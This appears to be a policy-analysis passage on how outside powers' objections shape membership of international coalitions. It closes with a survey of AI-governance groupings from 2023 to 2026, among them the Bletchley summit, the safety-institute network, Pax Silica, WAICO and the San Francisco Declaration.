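| Ukraine and Georgia, 2008 | Russia; the candidates and cautious members | Military threats, worse relations | All NATO members | No action plan, but an undated promise of membership |
| Finland and Sweden, 2022–24 | Russia; mainly the candidates | Military threats, energy cut-offs | All NATO members | Both joined, after Turkey and Hungary delayed them |
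| AIIB, 2014–15 | United States; allies thinking of joining | Disapproval, and no alternative to offer | China as convener, then the founders | Most allies joined, two after some months; Japan stayed out |
| South Korea, 2016–17 | China; South Korea | Limits on tourism, retail and entertainment, and an offer to lift them | South Korea, with the United States | THAAD stayed; Seoul disowned closer integration |
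| Taiwan and the economic framework, 2022 | China; partners expected its anger | Feared economic retaliation | United States as convener | No invitation, but a parallel agreement |

The admission rule explains less in these cases than the theory would suggest. NATO required unanimity in both 2008 and 2022, but Russia's objection had some support among members only in 2008. The United States drew up the list of participants in the economic framework itself, but it still seems to have deferred to its most nervous partners, because it wanted them to join and they could refuse.

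The results fit better with how much the deciding governments expected to gain from admission. Germany and France saw little benefit in an action plan for Ukraine, and the economic framework offered its members no market access. Finland's accession, by contrast, would give the allies a capable army on Russia's border, and the AIIB offered Britain a founder's seat. This explanation risks circularity, because one can easily conclude afterwards that a government that gave way can't have cared much. The best evidence is therefore what was visible beforehand, such as the framework's lack of tariff cuts.

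An objector also seems to do better when it asks for restraint than for a reversal. South Korea is the most useful case because the same Chinese pressure failed to remove a battery that was already in place but obtained a statement about steps that Seoul had not taken. This is what Crawford's theory of wedge strategies predicts. But asking only for restraint isn't enough, since the United States asked its allies only to stay out of the bank, and Russia asked Finland and Sweden only to stay out of NATO.

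The AIIB is the only case in which the United States objected and the only one in which the objector had no credible penalty, so either difference could explain why the protest failed. The failure doesn't show that American protests are weaker than Chinese ones, because Washington never tried to punish an ally for joining. All five cases are also famous, so they probably leave out conveners that quietly dropped a candidate or ignored a mild complaint.

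The comparison between 2008 and 2022 has the same problem, since the candidates, the members' view of Russia and Russia's spare military strength were all different. Ukraine's case helps a little, because it applied for rapid admission in September 2022, when the great majority of Ukrainians wanted to join, and NATO still didn't invite it. Weak public support may have mattered in 2008, but the members evidently had other reasons to hold back. By 2022 the main one was that admitting Ukraine could have brought the allies into its war with Russia. It is almost impossible to say whether they would have admitted Ukraine if Russia had never objected, because without a hostile Russia the promise to defend it would have committed them to very little.

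## Statistical studies and survey experiments on outside pressure

Statistical studies can cover hundreds of membership decisions that never made the news. The best-known ones measure parts of the process rather than how a protest affects an invitation. Some examine who gets into international organisations, others test whether China punishes governments that ignore its objections, and survey experiments test whether foreign threats make people more willing to give in.

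### Who gets into international organisations

In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Davis compares international organisations to social clubs. She draws on the membership rules of more than 300 organisations to argue that members favour friends and exclude rivals. In a later summary, *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), she adds that entry rules are often deliberately vague, which lets members admit an ally quickly on easy terms and make a rival wait.

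Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The Forces of Attraction*, tested this idea on 231 organisations that deal with economic matters, from 1949 to 2014. For each year they listed the states that could have belonged to each organisation and recorded which ones did. They excluded bodies that any state can join and, for regional bodies, states outside the region. This gave 570,695 combinations of state, organisation and year, and the state was a member in about 37 per cent of them.

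Their main measure of geopolitical alignment is the share of an organisation's members that are allied with a state, counting neutrality and non-aggression pacts as well as defence pacts. A second measure is whether the state is allied with the member that has the largest economy. They also checked their results using the similarity of states' overall sets of alliances and of their votes at the United Nations.

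Davis and Pratt found that states with more allies in an organisation were more likely to belong to it, even after they controlled for trade, income, type of government, past conflicts and distance. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of allies, from 15 to 42 per cent, raised the probability of membership by about 6 percentage points. An alliance with the largest economy raised it by 12 points. The effect of shared alliances was more than twice as large in security organisations as in economic ones, which is unsurprising because allies have an obvious reason to join security organisations together.

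Alignment could be correlated with membership without causing it, and Davis and Pratt acknowledge that their data make causes hard to identify. As one check, they looked at 68 states that had gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations with their new allies and less likely to join those of their former allies. This makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to old friendships. But a government that changes its alliances has often changed its economic policy too, and may have joined the new organisations for that reason.

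The study estimates that geopolitical alignment accounts for 44 per cent of membership decisions and trade for the other 56 per cent. These figures come from a model that weighs two explanations for each observation, one based on alliances and one on trade. The model doesn't include objections by outside states, so it would attribute even an exclusion caused by a protest to some mix of alliances and trade.

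The measure of alignment has a similar limit, because it covers a candidate's ties with the members but includes nothing about an objector. If a state has few allies in an organisation and doesn't belong to it, the members may have preferred their friends, the state may never have applied, or a powerful outsider may have pressed the members to exclude it. These cases look the same in the data. Protests could even hide some of the effect of alignment. An outside power has most reason to object to a candidate that is close to its rivals, so if its protests sometimes succeed, they will keep some well-aligned candidates out of organisations that would otherwise have admitted them.

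Stone (2023), reviewing Christina L. Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), points out that for most organisations we can see when a country joined but not whether it applied. In the book, the World Trade Organization is the exception, and alliances predict both applications and admissions there. Even so, countries opposed to the United States might not apply because they expect a refusal. Stone also asks whether alliances are a proxy for something else, such as shared culture or ideology.

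Alignment matters less in organisations with strict entry rules. This doesn't contradict the worked example of the three partners, which was about an outsider pressing one member, while this finding is about the candidate's own ties. In addition, Davis and Pratt count an organisation as strict if it requires a supermajority, unanimity or a committee's approval, but only unanimity gives every member a veto.

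It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to security coalitions or to groups that China leads. Carnegie (2024) notes in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* that members may admit a rival to restrain it. She thinks this motive may matter more in security organisations than in the economic ones the book mainly covers. She also cites researchers who argue that China uses its own institutions to reach countries with which it has weak ties. If so, China may be more willing than a Western convener to invite countries it is not close to.

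### Whether China carries out its threats

A threat over membership is more believable if the state making it has punished other governments for similar acts. The most studied example concerns foreign officials' meetings with the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. China regards these meetings as interference in its internal affairs and often warns that trade will suffer.

Fuchs and Klann (2013), in *Paying a visit*, tested whether countries export less to China after their governments meet the Dalai Lama, using exports from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They checked whether exports after a meeting fell below the level predicted by a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. A government might agree to a meeting only when it has little trade to lose, so they also made estimates based on the Dalai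 Lama's travels and the number of Tibet support groups in each country. Both should make a meeting more likely without affecting trade directly.

The 2010 working paper *Paying a Visit* found that when a country's head of state or government met the Dalai Lama, its exports to China fell by an average of 8.1 or 16.9 per cent, depending on the method. The loss disappeared in the second year after the meeting. It was mainly in machinery and transport equipment, and it appeared only from 2002 to 2008, under Hu Jintao. A government that judged the risk by China's behaviour in the 1990s would therefore have underestimated it.

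Using more detailed data, Lin, Hu and Fuchs (2016), in *How Do Firms Respond to Political Tensions?*, found a much shorter effect than Fuchs's earlier study had. They examined monthly Chinese customs records of machinery and transport equipment from 173 countries between 2000 and 2006. After a member of a foreign government met the Dalai Lama, the average Chinese importer bought about 30 per cent less from that country in the second quarter, and then its purchases recovered. The number of importing firms did not change significantly.

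Over a full year, the average importer's purchases fell by 10.8 per cent. The earlier annual data had implied a loss of 45.4 per cent for the same goods. Even 10.8 per cent may be too high, because it includes estimated losses in three quarters that were too small to distinguish from chance. If imports are spread evenly over the year, a 30 per cent loss in the remaining quarter comes to 7.5 per cent of the annual total.

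Politics seems to explain the loss better than ordinary changes in demand. State-owned firms cut their purchases by about 25 per cent in the second quarter, while private Chinese firms showed no significant reduction. The loss was larger when a head of state or government held the meeting, and close to zero when the comparison considered only whether the Dalai Lama had visited. Lin and colleagues note that the Chinese government does not have to order a boycott. Managers may cut imports because they expect trouble if they don't, just as a convener may drop a candidate before anyone protests.

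In one check, they used the Dalai Lama's travels and the support groups to account for governments choosing when to meet him, and the estimated loss was no longer statistically significant. A further test gave no sign that these choices had distorted the main result, so they preferred the simpler estimate. There is fairly good evidence for a short-lived loss, but its exact size is uncertain. None of these studies covers the years after 2008, and China's economy has grown enormously since then.

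### Norway after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government doesn't choose the winners. China nevertheless suspended high-level meetings and talks on a trade agreement, and lengthened border checks on Norwegian salmon.

Kolstad (2016), in *Too big to fault?*, compared Norway's exports to China with those of a "synthetic Norway", a weighted average of countries chosen to resemble it before the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. For total exports, this average was about two-thirds Iceland, with the Netherlands and Sweden making up most of the rest. A comparison with Norway's own 2010 exports would have hidden some of the loss, because its exports to China had been growing quickly. Kolstad estimated that Norway lost between $780 million and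 $1.3 billion in direct exports from 2011 to 2013, and that its exports would have been 10 to 16 per cent higher without the sanctions. Exports had largely recovered by 2014.

The range allows for the chance that Iceland or another comparison country gained some of Norway's sales, which would make Norway's loss look too large. To see how easily such a result could arise at random, Kolstad applied the same method to countries that had not faced these sanctions. Only Norway's loss in 2012, about 22 per cent of total exports, stood out, and only at the 10 per cent significance level.

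Direct export figures also leave out goods that reached China by another route. Garcia and Nguyen (2023), in *Market Integration through Smuggling*, studied monthly salmon trade from 1997 to 2018. From March 2011 onward, Vietnam tended to buy more Norwegian salmon in the month after China bought less. They found no such connection before the sanctions and concluded that smuggling had linked the two markets. *Effects of Insulting a Nation*, a thesis from a Norwegian business school, estimated that up to $560 million of salmon was re-exported. Kolstad put the loss in direct fish exports from 2011 to 2013 at no more than $176 million. The two figures may not cover the same years, but they suggest that exporters recovered a good part of the lost sales.

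Kolstad also asked whether the pressure changed Norway's foreign policy. In 2011 Norway agreed with China on UN human rights votes 6.5 percentage points more often than the synthetic control predicted. The difference disappeared the next year. He concludes that China can effectively use sanctions to influence democratic governments.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The General Assembly voted on 19 human rights resolutions that year, and Norway's divergence from the main comparison countries came from just one, a resolution on racism. Norway and China voted for it, while the European Union's members abstained. Norway may have wanted to please Beijing, but this vote required little sacrifice, since the resolution passed by 138 to 6.

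In 2013 Norway supported China's admission as an observer to the Arctic Council, a forum of states with territory in the far north, and in 2014 its government declined to meet the Dalai Lama. If China's sanctions caused the first decision, they would have helped China itself gain partial participation in a coalition. But Kolstad says that Norway might have made both decisions anyway, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the sanctions caused them.

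The political consequences also lasted longer than the measured loss of exports. Murphy and Li (2026), in *China's Economic Retaliation Against Norway After Liu Xiaobo's 2010 Nobel Peace Prize*, conclude that market adjustments reduced the economic harm, but a six-year diplomatic freeze significantly influenced Norway's policy on human rights. This is a judgement from a single case, but it suggests that a foreign ministry may fear losing access to Beijing even when its exporters are doing well.

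Researchers have also compiled broader lists of Chinese coercion. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted 152 cases from 2010 to 2020, and MERICS, a German research institute, counted 123 cases of economic coercion from 2010 to early 2022. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the Australian list also includes measures such as detentions and restrictions on official travel. These lists show which disputes China cares about and what tools it uses, but they can't show how often protests succeed, because a government that gives way early may never appear on them.

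The Dalai Lama and Norwegian studies suggest that a partner deciding whether to admit a candidate may lose fewer exports, and for less time, than officials fear. But averages can hide losses that last longer or fall heavily on a few businesses. Some of China's limits on group tours to South Korea lasted for years, and a loss that is small for a country can still ruin a fishing company or hotel. The studies also measure the cost only for governments that became targets. Governments with more to lose may have avoided meeting the Dalai Lama, so a meeting could have cost them more than the estimates suggest.

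### Whether threats make the public resist

A government may find it harder to give way if foreign pressure angers its own citizens. In *Coercion and Provocation* (2021), Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang used survey experiments to show that a hostile act can make people in the target country more determined, and that concern for their country's reputation and honour may help explain why. They studied military confrontation, in which backing down can look like a national humiliation. Leaving another country out of a naval exercise is less likely to look that way.

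Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit (2018) studied economic pressure on Israel in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*. In 2015 the European Union decided to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Among the Israelis they surveyed, the decision increased both support for hardline policies and hostility towards Europe. They also ran an experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents were likely to support concessions only in response to a comprehensive boycott by a country they saw as a key strategic ally.

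This suggests that the same demand may be received differently depending on who makes it. An outside protest usually comes from a rival of at least some of the partners, so it may well provoke resistance if the public hears about it. But if a protector made the demand, such as the United States asking an ally to drop a Chinese technology supplier, voters might consider the value of the alliance as well as their annoyance at the pressure. The Israeli result gives some reason to expect this, but it comes from a long-running territorial conflict and may not apply to a choice of telecoms equipment.

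This evidence has other limits. Officials often decide whom to invite before the public knows who was considered, so voters may never hear of a foreign protest, let alone get angry about it. Survey respondents also face no consequences for favoring defiance, while a minister has to answer to exporters whose goods are stuck in port. A government might therefore quietly comply with a foreign demand even if most voters would resent it.

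An experiment on membership could give every respondent the same account of a proposed exercise and vary only what an outside state does. The state would stay silent in one version, object without a threat in another, and threaten trade in a third. Researchers would ask whether the government should invite the candidate. A fourth version, with a credible promise not to retaliate, would show how much of any reluctance came from fear of entrapment. Researchers could usefully repeat the experiment with serving or former officials, because they usually make these decisions.

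### The protests that never had to happen

When a coalition excludes a candidate because it expects an outside state to object, there is often no protest for researchers to count. The success rate of open protests can therefore be far lower than the share of candidates that the objector's hostility keeps out.

Suppose an outside state dislikes 20 candidates for various coalitions. Conveners never invite ten of the candidates because they expect the state to protest. They consider the other ten, the state protests openly against all ten, and the conveners exclude two.

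| Group | Candidates | Kept out | Share kept out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open protests | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Never invited because of an expected protest | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All candidates | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The public record shows that protests succeed 20 per cent of the time, yet 12 of the 20 candidates were kept out. Both figures are correct. The success rate is useful to a convener that has already received a protest, but the share of candidates kept out is a closer measure of the objector's influence on who belongs to coalitions.

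The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the objector privately protested about another ten candidates and the conveners ignored every one of those protests. The total would then be 12 exclusions out of 30 protests, or 40 per cent. Press reports can also make protests look too successful, because a dispute that keeps a candidate out is more newsworthy than a note that a foreign ministry files away.

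We also need to know who would have been invited without the objector. In the example, all ten candidates in the second group would have been invited if no protest had been expected, but real cases are less clear. If five of those ten would have been left out anyway, perhaps for lack of money or suitable ships, the objector's hostility would account for at most seven exclusions out of 20, or 35 per cent. The two candidates in the first group might also have been left out for other reasons.

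Ten open protests would be a small sample even without these problems. If they were a random sample, two successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 per cent for the true success rate. Researchers would need many more cases to say much about which kinds of protest work.

Davis and Pratt began with all the states that could have joined an organisation, so their data include states that nobody invited, which a list of disputes would leave out. But the data don't show which states applied, which ones the members considered or who objected.

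Datasets of joint military exercises have a similar gap. Those compiled by the political scientists Vito D'Orazio and Jordan Bernhardt record which exercises took place and which countries took part, but were not designed to record objections or rejected candidates. In a list of participants, Australia's absence from the Malabar exercises between 2008 and 2019 looks the same as Brazil's, although Australia had asked to send observers and Brazil had no obvious reason to take part.

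A better dataset would define who counts as a candidate before looking at who took part. For a naval exercise, candidates might include every state with a suitable navy that had recently trained with at least two of the participants. For each candidate, researchers would record whether it asked to join, whether the convener considered it, who objected and when, and what status it received. They would need to mark missing information separately from evidence that no one objected.

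Researchers could compare similar candidates that differ in how strongly an outside power objects to them, or follow one candidate as the objector's attitude changes. They could also use changes in a partner's trade with the objector, because fear of retaliation should weaken as that trade declines.

Much of this information is in public statements, budgets and exercise reports, and researchers could start collecting it now. The reasons for not inviting someone are harder to find because most are in early guest lists and internal notes that governments may keep closed for decades.

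## The record so far: governments in AI coalitions, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 governments have formed several coalitions to deal with AI. Some test AI systems for dangerous abilities, while others try to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It is usually easy to see which governments were absent, but the reasons are hard to find because most coalitions keep their discussions about membership private.

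| Arrangement | Whose place was in question | Known objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | China, which attended only part of it | Reluctance among other invited governments |
| Network of AI safety institutes, from 2024 | China, which is not a member | None on the public record |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Taiwan, which takes part without having signed | China, after the first summit |
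| WAICO, from July 2026 | Kazakhstan, which joined | A draft US letter against belonging to both WAICO and Pax Silica |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Nobody in particular | China, to the grouping as a whole |

### Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted governments and companies to discuss the gravest risks from the most advanced systems, and he decided to invite China. Press reports at the time described American, Japanese and EU officials as reluctant about inviting China.

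All three were attending the summit themselves, so these were objections from fellow participants rather than outside protests. Britain controlled the guest list, so the objections weren't vetoes. But Britain needed the Americans in particular, since American companies had built most of the leading systems.

Sunak also faced opposition at home. In September 2023 newspapers revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation to China. Sunak refused, arguing that a serious strategy for AI had to involve the world's leading AI powers.

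China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke on the first day. It also signed the summit's declaration, along with the United States, the EU and more than two dozen other countries. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and company heads that did not include China. They agreed on a plan for governments to test new AI models before release. The British government had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions meant for like-minded countries.

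Britain knew about the allies' doubts before it made this decision. It is unclear whether they made much difference, because Britain had its own reasons to keep Chinese officials out of talks on testing. Sunak could also tell his critics that China would miss the sensitive sessions, while telling Beijing that it was still included. The reluctance of three important partners did not keep China out, but it may have contributed to China's partial participation.

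### The network of safety institutes

The second day of the Bletchley summit probably mattered more than the first for who would later work together. Ten countries and the EU backed the testing plan that day. In Seoul in May 2024, the same eleven endorsed a declaration and said they intended to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The United States hosted the resulting network's first meeting in San Francisco that November.

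*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. Germany and Italy also backed it, but they now take part only through the EU.

No public record shows that anyone protested against Chinese membership or that China asked to join. China may have been absent because it had no institute to send, although France set up its institute at about the same time as China and was a founding member. China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025, three months after the network's first meeting.

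A simpler explanation is that the members built the network from an existing group of friendly governments. This would fit Davis and Pratt's finding that states tend to join organisations in which they have allies. If this explanation is right, the important decision came at Bletchley, when Britain chose whom to invite to the second day, and nobody had to exclude China again after that.

China can still use some of the network's work. The members completed their first guidance on testing in 2026 and published it, so Chinese developers can read it. It covers how to choose tests, compare results, and find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities. China misses the contacts among officials and whatever the members share privately. In an article AISI summarised, Canada's institute recommended that evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive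 details, such as test data on biological or cyber weapons and ways around a model's safeguards.

China has taken part in some AI safety work. It nominated a member of the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. China also signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while Britain and the United States refused to. Because those two countries had been invited and attended, the list of signatories alone is a misleading guide to who was excluded.

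### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The initiative is about supply chains rather than safety, and it covers areas from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Taiwan did not sign, despite its dominance in advanced chips.

The State Department had left Taiwan off the list of participants and guests it published the day before, but a fact sheet on the initiative's website credited Taiwan with "guest contributions", alongside the EU, Canada and the OECD. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He said Taiwan had accepted an American invitation and joined the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors.

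Helberg said Washington had not wanted to duplicate talks it was already holding with Taipei in the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, which the two governments set up in 2020. When a reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he asked for room to "let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

In January 2026, the two sides in the dialogue signed a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, led its delegation. Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry, the Taipei Times reported. The statement gave Taiwan some of the substance of membership through a separate document, as a trade agreement had done after Taiwan was excluded from the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework.

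Helberg's explanation is accurate but incomplete. The separate talks took place and led to the statement, but the United States had also signed separate technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025, and all three signed the Pax Silica Declaration. A separate channel therefore doesn't prevent a government from signing, and Helberg did not say why it would in Taiwan's case.

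Taiwan was one of several surprising absences. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP noted that India and Vietnam were missing, and the American think tank CEPA noted the absence of the Netherlands and Germany. CEPA also complained that the criteria for taking part were unclear. India was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, which is a more obvious explanation for its absence than any protest.

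Several of these governments joined within months. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands were among nine new signatories at the second summit in June 2026. The EU and the Netherlands had held a lesser status only briefly before signing. The EU wanted more secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). India and the United Arab Emirates have also signed. Taiwan sent its deputy minister of digital affairs to the June summit but was still a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

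China's known protest came on 24 December 2025, twelve days after the first summit. Peng Qing'en, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that China firmly opposed the United States giving Taiwanese separatists a stage, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. A translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office* shows that he was answering a question about Taiwan sending representatives to the summit, so he was objecting to Taiwan's presence even as a guest. Guest status therefore did not prevent a complaint from Beijing, if that was Washington's reason for choosing it.

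No public evidence shows that a Chinese protest kept Taiwan from signing. Peng spoke too late to have influenced the December list. His remarks came before the January statement and the June summit, but Taiwan took part in both.

American officials may still have left Taiwan out because they expected China to object. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it opposes any agreement "with sovereign connotations and an official nature" between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with China. A spokesman said this about a US trade deal with Taiwan, but American officials could easily have predicted the same objection to Taiwan signing a declaration among governments. President Trump was also trying to preserve a trade truce with China.

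Helberg's mention of "sensitive conversations" fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that officials may have wanted to finish that trade deal before discussing anything else. In December 2025 the United States and Taiwan were still negotiating the deal, which would cut tariffs on Taiwanese exports and direct Taiwanese investment into American technology. Several accounts attributed Taiwan's exclusion from the economic framework to other partners' fears, but nothing comparable has appeared about the members of Pax Silica.

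### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 governments, including Kazakhstan's, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Three weeks earlier, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, had been in Washington to sign the Pax Silica Declaration.

Kazakhstan had reasons to join both the American and Chinese initiatives. It doesn't produce the main technologies its AI plans require, and it would like a say in the rules, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. Its governments have also long tried to stay on good terms with competing powers. In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat next to Xi Jinping and told the audience that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

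In an August article carried by The Indian Express, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling other governments to choose. The draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a declaration of shared aims that Washington had promoted in June. Some signatories belonged to Pax Silica, and others had only expressed interest in working with the United States on AI.

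The drafters described Pax Silica as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They didn't name China or WAICO. An American official told Reuters more bluntly that countries "can't have it both ways".

This demand for exclusivity combines outside and inside pressure. The United States is not in WAICO and has no vote there, so its objection to Kazakhstan's membership is an outside protest. But it convenes Pax Silica and can set conditions there from inside. Washington could hardly expect China to turn Kazakhstan away, but it could make Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica depend on leaving WAICO. For governments that had signed only the June statement, the letter would have served as a warning about future admission.

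How much pressure this puts on Kazakhstan depends on what Pax Silica gives it beyond ordinary trade. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and the United States has committed $50 million to a system for speeding trusted cargo through customs. But Kazakhstan doesn't need to be a signatory to sell minerals to American buyers. If it could keep most of that business after leaving, the threat of losing membership would be fairly weak.

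Washington would also lose something by removing Kazakhstan. The country produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A company there also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a chipmaking metal whose export China has restricted. The State Department had praised Kazakhstan's mineral reserves when the country joined in June, so expelling it two months later would have been awkward.

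The wording of the draft would let American officials avoid that by deciding that WAICO's expectations do not conflict with those of Pax Silica, at least for now. The Times of Central Asia asked what Kazakhstan had actually promised to do in WAICO, and whether that affected any Pax Silica project. If the answer is "not much", Washington could drop the demand without admitting that it had backed down.

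There is no public evidence that the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later it still hadn't publicly adopted the draft's position.

Kazakhstan stayed in both groups. In October RUSI counted 25 signatories of Pax Silica, and only Kazakhstan also belonged to WAICO. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio met Kazakhstan's foreign minister in Samarkand that month, he spoke of expanding cooperation on digital infrastructure, energy security and natural resources. The American summary of the meeting in Qazinform's *Foreign media on Kazakhstan* does not mention WAICO. Rubio may have raised it privately, but in public he did not treat Kazakhstan as a country about to lose its place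 in Pax Silica.

The other 24 signatories' absence from WAICO is not proof that the American position worked. WAICO's founders signed in July and the draft letter became public in August, so the letter can't explain why the others stayed away at the start. Many were close American allies that would probably not have joined anyway, though some may have guessed how Washington would react.

The leak could still have an effect, because every government concerned has now been able to read the warning in the press, whether or not it received a copy. But these governments have also seen Kazakhstan ignore the warning for months without any visible penalty. The next useful evidence will come if another Pax Silica member wants to join WAICO, especially one with less uranium than Kazakhstan.

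### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed another declaration in San Francisco. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, as President Trump has ordered the US government to do.

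The ten agreed that economic security is part of national security and set out which technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. These include the goods, software and knowledge behind AI, and the ports, power supplies and networks that its supply chains rely on. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, the signatories also planned working groups on five subjects: rules that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI itself. The last group could bring Pax Silica closer to safety work, although nobody has yet said what it will do.

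Neither Taiwan nor Kazakhstan signed, but this is weak evidence about either of them because about fifteen other Pax Silica signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, didn't sign either. The State Department called the meeting a retreat for founders, but that doesn't fully explain who signed, because India and Qatar had not been founding signatories.

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded the next day that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and the division of countries by ideology, VOA reported. Ten days after the signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the signatories as an "exclusive small circle".

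These complaints were about the group itself. Neither Mao nor the newspaper is known to have asked the members to drop a particular country, as Beijing does when Taiwan is involved. China may also have sent démarches, as it did to the Quad governments in 2007, but none has become public. None of the ten members has withdrawn.

### Whether direct talks affect other countries' seats

Four days after the signing, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. In September their governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

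The incident channel wasn't yet working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides would use the Shenzhen meetings to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Xi told Trump that they should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

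Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that neither government put this in a written statement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement.

Talks like these could let China influence who joins American coalitions. A president might postpone Taiwan's membership to get a trade deal or a working incident channel. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to handle the Taiwan issue properly, and by the Chinese account, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Washington could likewise ask Beijing not to recruit Pax Silica members for WAICO.

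The public record gives little sign that either has happened. The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the next day it tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. It could easily have waited a week if it had been willing to sacrifice its coalitions for a friendlier meeting. Taiwan had no full seat in Pax Silica before the September agreement, so the talks can't have taken one away, though they could be prolonging the delay. Kazakhstan was in both groups in July and was still in both in October.

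This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the leaders evidently agree on some things without writing them down. If Trump had privately told Xi that Taiwan would not become a signatory, outsiders would see what they see now. The best evidence of whether such an understanding exists would be a change in Taiwan's status soon after a meeting. If the United States admitted Taiwan while talks with China were going well, that would be fairly strong evidence that Beijing had not gained a say over Taiwan's membership. If Taiwan stopped being invited even as a guest, it would be more likely that Beijing had.

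### Whether to include China in safety work

One argument for including China is that a safety arrangement without it would cover only part of the problem. Chinese developers have made rapid gains with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A dangerous flaw in one of these models could harm people in countries whose governments have no official way to ask Beijing about it.

The gap is smaller for models already released in this form, because foreign institutes can download and test them without permission. They can't do this with models that are still in development or that a company keeps private. According to the same Reuters report on the draft letter, Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. Such restrictions would make cooperation more valuable.

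Supporters of inclusion can also point to the danger of misunderstanding. If an AI system developed in one country attacked computers in another, the victims might mistake it for a deliberate government attack. A quick, credible warning could prevent a crisis, but only if the two governments already have a way to send one and some reason to believe it. Including China might also give it a stake in common safety standards. It is less clear whether exclusion pushed China to found WAICO, since China may have wanted its own organisation anyway.

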